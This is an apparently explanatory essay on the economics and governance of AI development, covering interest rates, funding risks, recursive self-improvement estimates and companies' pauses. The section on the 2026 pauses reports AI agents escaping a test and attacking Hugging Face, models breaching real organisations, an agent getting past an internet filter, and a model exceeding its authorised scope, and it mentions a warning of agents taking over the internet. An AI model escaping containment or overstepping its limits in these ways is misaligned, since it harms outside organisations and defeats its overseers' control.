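A 20% chance that investors will become much richer barely moves the interest rate, because a bond's value comes mostly from the futures in which its owner still needs the money. For the same reason, if investors saw a 20% chance of everyone dying within 30 years, the rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points.

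Real interest rates have risen. The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds was slightly below zero in late 2021 and about 2.5% in 2025. But most of that rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. Government deficits can also raise rates. So can the AI boom, because companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, whether or not lenders expect AGI.

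Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these confusions in a 2025 study of bond yields in the weeks around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, this means investors expected slower growth or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Either would be a strange reaction to an impressive release. Perhaps the releases disappointed investors, or perhaps workers who feared losing their jobs began to save more, which the formula for an average person leaves out. The sample was also small, so other news could have affected the result.

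Caleb Maresca (2025) argues that the effect on rates should be larger than the formula implies. If each household's share of AI labour depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives, households will compete for wealth beforehand. In his model, this competition pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates have been far below that level, so either few investors expect such a future or few of those who do are acting on it.

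The interest-rate evidence suggests that bond investors don't consider AGI nearly certain in the next decade or two. The companies building data centres can still raise money from people who expect only that AI will sell well. The boom therefore depends less on belief in AGI, but investors could withdraw after a few years of weak sales, even if researchers thought AGI was close. If investors did come to expect AGI, interest rates would rise, and other projects that are slow to pay off would become harder to fund.

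### How the money could run out

A funding stall would probably begin with companies that have to borrow. UDN reports that the shares of smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, had been unstable for weeks by late October 2026, because interest rates were rising and investors feared that lenders would withdraw. For example, one of these companies might plan a $10 billion data centre that would earn $2.4 billion a year for six years. If it can raise money at 8%, those earnings are worth $11.1 billion today, and it goes ahead. At 12% they are worth $9.9 billion, and it cancels the project even if demand for computing is unchanged.

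Data centres already under construction would still open, so developers would notice little for a year or more. After that, their computing capacity would grow more slowly than planned. They would have to choose between serving customers and training new models, and a developer short of cash would probably favour the customers. On the earlier scale, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points of capability. If such a developer had planned to quadruple the compute for its largest training run each year but could now afford an increase of only 30%, its yearly gain from compute would fall from 6.0 points to 1.1, though better methods would still add something.

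Sales could then suffer too, because a developer that can't offer a much better model has less to sell. Lenders who see its growth slow will charge more for the next loan. If several developers cut back at the same time, data centre owners would have chips they couldn't rent out, and the equipment securing their debts would lose value.

The largest companies could slow this process considerably. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September 2026. Without outside funding, it could still spend that much on data centres every year, almost a quarter less than its plan for 2026. So a loss of investor confidence would be more likely to stop hyperscalers' spending from growing than to end it. That would slow research if each improvement costs more than the last, but researchers who found cheaper methods would still have a great deal of computing capacity.

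Lower spending alone wouldn't be evidence that this had begun. Microsoft reduced its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, but only because outside companies had delivered data-centre capacity late. Shortages of chips or power would also delay training runs. The price of renting chips would help distinguish the causes, because it should rise when equipment is scarce and fall when customers run out of money. Other signs would be bond sales that fail for lack of buyers, companies paying to escape their contracts, and developers whose largest training runs stop growing.

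By late November 2026, only the start of this sequence was visible. Share prices had fallen and some borrowers were under pressure, but the largest companies still planned to spend more, and Anthropic had just raised $107 billion.

### After the railway mania

Investors can lose a lot of money on a technology that goes on to succeed. British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Over the same seven years, the railway network grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000, and passenger numbers about tripled. Many shareholders had correctly expected railways to be important but overestimated what the companies would earn.

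Construction continued after the crash partly because investors had paid only a small deposit on their shares and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. Spending on new lines peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did, as companies collected this money from increasingly unhappy shareholders. Today's contracts for chips and computing capacity could similarly keep AI spending up for a while.

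By then the companies had almost stopped planning new lines. Parliament approved more than 4,500 miles of railway in 1846 and fewer than 20 in 1849. The track already laid would still serve passengers for decades. If AI investors stopped spending, they would leave behind buildings and power connections, but most of their money has gone on chips that may be obsolete in six years. The trained models would also remain, and businesses could spend years learning to use them even if nobody paid to train a much larger one.

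## Whether research speeds itself up

Even if investors keep paying for research, their money may buy less progress each year, because researchers usually find the easier ideas first. Two feedback loops can offset this. Better products bring in more money for the next round of research, and AI systems can do some of the research.

### More researchers for each doubling

Research effort has risen steeply in many industries while each researcher has achieved less, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For example, the number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the fall in the chip industry's research productivity at about 6.8%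 a year, a rate that would halve productivity in about ten years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, questions whether steady doubling is the right standard. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first. If that takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them adds nearly two million times as much as a researcher did in the early 1970s. A chip company, though, cares most about whether the next doubling will earn more than it costs. Chip sales grew enough to pay for the extra researchers, so progress continued for decades even as ideas became harder to find.

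### When growth speeds up

In 1995 Charles Jones, whose later model of extinction risk appeared above, proposed a model of growth that can describe this. Let A be capability and R research spending. In a simple version, capability improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ.

φ measures how past progress affects new progress, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. λ is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If both are 0.5 and spending stays constant, the percentage growth rate of capability falls by 29% each time capability doubles.

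Now suppose better technology attracts more money, so that R is proportional to A^η. If η is 0.8, a 10% rise in capability increases research spending by about 8%. The rate of improvement becomes proportional to A^(φ + λη). Capability's percentage growth rate then rises if φ + λη is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and falls if it is below 1. The table shows what happens if φ and λ are both 0.5 and capability starts out growing at 50% a year, compounded continuously.

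| | η = 0.8 | η = 1 | η = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ + λη | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| First tenfold improvement | 5.2 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| Second | 6.5 years | 4.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Third | 8.2 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

With η at 1.2, the formula gives infinite capability after 20 years, so something in the model would have to change before then. With η at 0.8, growth slows very gradually and comes nowhere near stalling. After a thousandfold improvement, capability is still growing by 25% a year.

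In the model, if imitators always take half of a developer's revenue, and research spending halves as a result, growth is 29% slower at every level of capability. But η stays the same, so growth that was speeding up still speeds up. Low private returns would turn acceleration into a slowdown only if the share of revenue that developers keep shrank as the technology improved.

When growth is steady, capability grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research spending, a ratio economists call the return to research. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 6.8%, so the return was about five. At that rate, each doubling of density needed only about a seventh more research than the one before.

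### Money from better models

In AI, research already brings in revenue that funds more research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026.

This does not necessarily mean that any company was growing faster than before. According to Todd, OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. For example, if one company has $9 billion of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

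Anthropic's growth has since slowed. According to the company, its quarterly revenue rose about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but only about 1.5-fold in the third quarter, when it was short of computing power. Even growth of 1.5-fold a quarter amounts to about fivefold a year. Developers also spend investors' money on research, so η depends partly on what investors expect and could fall quickly if they became pessimistic.

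### AI that does the research

In the research loop, better AI speeds up research even if spending stays the same. Suppose φ and λ are both 0.5 and η is 0.8, so growth slows down with the money loop alone. If AI also makes effective research effort rise as A^0.3, the sum becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 1.05, and growth speeds up. With the research loop alone, the sum would be 0.65, and growth would also slow down.

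Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the research loop is. (The lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and he had no part in the study of killer acquisitions.) They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. It would if

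return to research × extra research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1.

Compute efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have grown at about the same rate, so each doubling of inputs has come with about one doubling of efficiency, a return of about one. Chips had a return of about five, so AI research seems to need much faster growth in inputs to keep up its pace. Raising efficiency by a factor of e, about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). With a return of about one, AI research can therefore sustain an acceleration if each additional point increases research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

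To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and his co-authors compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. If AI made no difference in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the loop appears to have been too weak during this period.

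The 15% threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in inputs, the return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% from the survey. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

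An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, the other remains, so overall efficiency can at most double, and progress would then slow down. Cunningham and his co-authors also expect AI to be better at research whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making existing software run faster, than at inventing a new model design.

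The pace of progress alone isn't enough to tell how strongly research speeds itself up. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and it can become self-amplifying before anyone notices faster progress. Improvements that spread between companies can also make research self-amplifying across the industry when it isn't at any single company. Suppose a 1% improvement at one of two similar companies leads to a further 0.6% improvement there and, because ideas leak, 0.6% at its rival. Within either company alone, the improvements would shrink with each round, but together the companies gain 1.2% from every 1%. Leaks that reduce an inventor's profit could therefore make research faster.

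### Anthropic's figures and an outside check

Most evidence on whether AI research speeds itself up comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. It reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally better models.

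Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7 times. None of these published estimates amounted to a sustained doubling.

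Anthropic also let METR study its internal data and interview its staff for about 11 weeks. In November METR reported that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR estimated the overall speed-up at about two times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

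METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but considered that figure very uncertain. If it is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that much of the speed-up probably came from faster growth in inputs such as spending, but do not determine how much AI contributed. Training compute is only one input, so more staff or more experiments could still have contributed.

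In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less. Suppose people's work takes up half of a project's time, and waiting for experiments to finish takes up the other half. Doing the work 12 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

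METR's result also has weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic might have improved quickly because it was catching up with competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

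METR takes no payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it access to their models, but it still contradicted Anthropic on some points. It said Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

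### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete real internal research tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on general test scores give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By Naam's reading, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts predicted.

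Part of the gap arises because the test times come from skilled programmers who are new to the task. An expert who knows the work could be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave the estimates three or four times too long. The growth over time is harder to interpret because if researchers give a better model harder tasks of the same length, its success rate may not rise even though it is doing more useful work.

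Naam's evidence therefore doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. A model that can reliably do only short tasks could still speed up research a great deal if researchers give it hundreds of them a day and quickly notice its failures. But people would still have to plan the work and check the results.

### How fast the best models are improving

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about eight before. In September 2026, it estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So the best score began rising faster around 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since.

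METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The time horizon and ECI agree fairly well. Naam reports that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success, so a gain of 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months.

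The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the growth in their horizons probably exaggerated progress in those years.

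The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

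On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that included longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Anthropic's own evidence is more favourable. In its comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing well between options in an existing project may be easier than designing a useful test from scratch.

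The record so far shows no stall. Progress accelerated around 2024 and looks mostly steady in public since then. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos with no faster trend afterwards. Anthropic's unreleased models show a further acceleration, but only at one company and mainly on tasks with checkable answers. One doubling of the pace also doesn't show that the research loop can sustain itself, since a company could speed up once and then stay at the new pace.

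### Chips, memory and power

Money speeds up research only if suppliers can provide more equipment. Suppose developers spend 50% more on chips this year, but factories can make only 20% more chips. The average price then rises by 25%. If this continued, it would reduce an η of 1.2 in the earlier model to about 0.54, and φ + λη from 1.1 to 0.77. Until new factories opened, growth would slow down instead of speeding up.

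One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips for AI, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. High prices encourage these companies to expand, but factories take years to build, and the companies may hesitate to spend billions of dollars on factories that might not open until the boom has ended.

Electricity supply is also slow to expand, because new power stations and grid connections take years to build. If Anthropic doubled its 3.5 gigawatts of capacity every year, as it aims to do next year, it would need 56 gigawatts by 2030, more than a tenth of average US electricity use. More efficient chips would let it do more research with each gigawatt. Another obstacle is local opposition, which led to at least 20 US data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by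 Cunningham and his co-authors.

These limits matter because much of the progress has come from compute. Cunningham and his co-authors use figures that imply a threefold improvement in efficiency adds about seven ECI points a year, and four- to fivefold growth in training compute adds another nine or ten. The total is close to the 14–15 points that Epoch AI measured, though little public data exists on training compute since 2024. If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the yearly gain would fall by more than half.

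It could fall further, because many new methods work best in very large models. One study that Cunningham and his co-authors cite found that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, a developer might discover a much better method but gain nothing until it had enough compute to use it. Automated researchers would face the same problem, since they also need chips to test their ideas. Even so, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion.

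Over a longer period, the size of the economy also limits compute. If the four largest hyperscalers and AI investors kept raising their capital expenditure by 80% a year, it would grow from about $740 billion in 2026 to $7.8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. Spending growth would have to slow well before then, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

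## Promises to slow down and what they cost

Shortages of chips, power or money could slow research, but companies could also choose to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal structures meant to protect a public mission from the pursuit of profit, and both have stopped some of their work for safety reasons. These structures affect the pace of research if they reduce what a company gains by hurrying, or if they let people who don't share that gain decide how fast to go.

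### Capping investors' profit

The capped-profit company that OpenAI created in 2019 limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. Anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

Suppose the caps on investors' profits total $100 billion, and AGI would earn investors $1 trillion without them. At a discount rate of 10%, receiving $1 trillion in five years instead of six is worth about $58 billion today. Receiving $100 billion one year earlier is worth only $5.8 billion, so the caps remove 90% of the reward for speed. But they change nothing if profits stay below the caps, as they would in most ordinary commercial successes. They also do little to stop a race, because investors who expect a rival to take the whole market still have $100 billion to lose.

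OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025, which gave investors more reason to want speed. But its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. The agreement also requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety.

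Refusing may be hard in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the employees could have taken most of the company's value with them if they left.

### Permission to earn less

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

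This protects directors who turn down a profitable launch, but it doesn't require them to turn one down. The law doesn't set how much weight directors should give the public's interests, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue if directors give them too little. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Few public benefit corporations have listed their shares, and those few are much smaller (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*), so there is little evidence of how often a company of Anthropic's size would do this.

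### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has also divided control among several groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board, is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company.

| Group | What it can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board's seats |
| Seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the remaining directors |
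| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the same vote |
| Other employees | Votes on a few special matters |
| Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally nothing |

The founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single special share. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can outvote every other shareholder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but it could elect directors who would. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

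The founders' special share will eventually expire. Once most of them have left, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* An outsider would then need several years to replace the board.

For now, impatient shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, but the founders have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, which were worth $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have made a non-binding promise to give away 80% of their shares, but the remaining 20% would still be worth $4 billion each. Whatever its share structure, Anthropic could also lose customers to a better model, and it must pay for the computing it has booked.

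### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

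The new condition exempts Anthropic from pausing when a pause would hurt its competitive position most. A month's delay uses up a quarter of a four-month lead but only a twenty-fourth of a two-year lead. Amodei wrote in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of a few months is too small to count as significant, the old promise would almost never apply.

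### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Company and month | What it stopped | What led to it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
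| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of training | Followed the breaches during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got around an internet filter | No end date |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date |
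| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A wish to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company's post *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted. Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

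News reports disagree about why OpenAI paused training in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it is unclear from public reports whether it has. In late October Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to release a GPT-6.2 Astra, so he evidently didn't think its work had stopped for good.

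OpenAI's August pause had no obvious commercial cost. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after its largest run restarted. Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz blames weak reactions to several Claude models, customers' concerns about its data retention, and the strength of Astra. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some sales, though customers could still buy the previous version.

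Anthropic's November delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so it could postpone every later stage. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. The delay did not necessarily cause this rise, since other news may have moved the shares and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

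The prospectus described that delay as a way to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, since a theft could quickly end its lead. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than one that benefited only the public.

A company can also hold back a release without slowing its research. After Amodei's September essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Employees can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic now bars a new frontier model from this work for 14 days after training, except for safety research.

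### The case for slowing everyone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, that safety research could not keep up, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how poor existing safeguards were. He warned that a somewhat more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

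He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to development, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments such as China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon followed. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic won't take the other steps alone.

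The earlier example of a developer that earns $1 billion a month during a four-month lead shows why a company might want this. If the developer releases six weeks late and its rivals don't wait, it loses about $1.4 billion of the $3.9 billion the lead is worth. If everyone waits six weeks, it earns the same money later, and the delay costs it only about $0.05 billion. Waiting alone also achieves less, since Gan's model suggests rivals would barely slow down in response.

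On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a statement carried by Hindustan Times. The promise seems to go further than the prospectus, but it includes no test for when Anthropic should stop and no penalty if it doesn't. In an interview the same day, he compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200, and has chosen 90, which is still 50% faster than before.

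Eleven days later, in a second essay, Amodei called for a law requiring tests that could block a release and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The article also reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's current measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

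How long such a wait delays research depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose it would make research 20% faster than the old model does. In 90 days with the old model, researchers do work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 15 days. If the new model made research five times as fast, the same wait would delay them by 72 days. The rule would therefore have little effect on gradual progress but a large effect on a sudden acceleration.

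### Marketing, or too little

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan website, quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic missed its training schedule and called the delay moral restraint. On this view, Anthropic wants a speed limit so that competitors have to wait while it catches up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the limit, and that large companies would end up writing the rules.

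The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls the September proposal a gift to established developers, which can afford regulation more easily than newcomers. It also questions the independence of evaluators, because Anthropic is paying one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. That is a fair concern about any inspector whose client can decline to renew the contract. The objection about newcomers is weaker for the November version, because Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies.

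Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei himself has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that someone who believes AI could end humanity shouldn't be running Anthropic.

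Amodei answers that responsible companies can improve the rest of the industry. When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this but points out that Anthropic, by racing, also encourages its rivals to race. He thinks a company could have the same good influence from second place. He also says evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

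Some of these criticisms hold whatever Amodei's motives are. A sincere founder and a cynical one would both rather delay alongside their rivals than alone, because they would lose less. Supporting a law that could block Anthropic's own releases is better evidence of sincerity than a slogan, but the company gives up little until such a law passes.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Competition law is one obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without weighing their benefits. These include agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output, and a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like one.

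A good motive might not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The court rejected the society's defence that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Companies that break antitrust law risk heavy fines, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

If the agreement is part of a real collaboration, a court may weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies are therefore safer if they fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, but that arrangement doesn't commit them to slowing down. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Evan Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's proposed solution, a waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

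The companies would also have to check that everyone was complying. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Evaluators inside each company could see much more than a satellite can, if every company let them in.

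Governments may not want the race to slow. President Trump dismissed the September essay, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does little to solve these problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September and agreed to internal safety controls, outside auditors and a board committee on safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce the Accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies can develop AI, so Gan is probably right that it won't slow the race.

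### What would change a company's decision

Suppose the developer with the four-month lead could spend six weeks on safety work that would cut the chance of a $200 billion accident by one percentage point. The work would prevent $2 billion in expected damage and cost the developer $1.4 billion, so waiting would benefit the world as a whole but not the developer.

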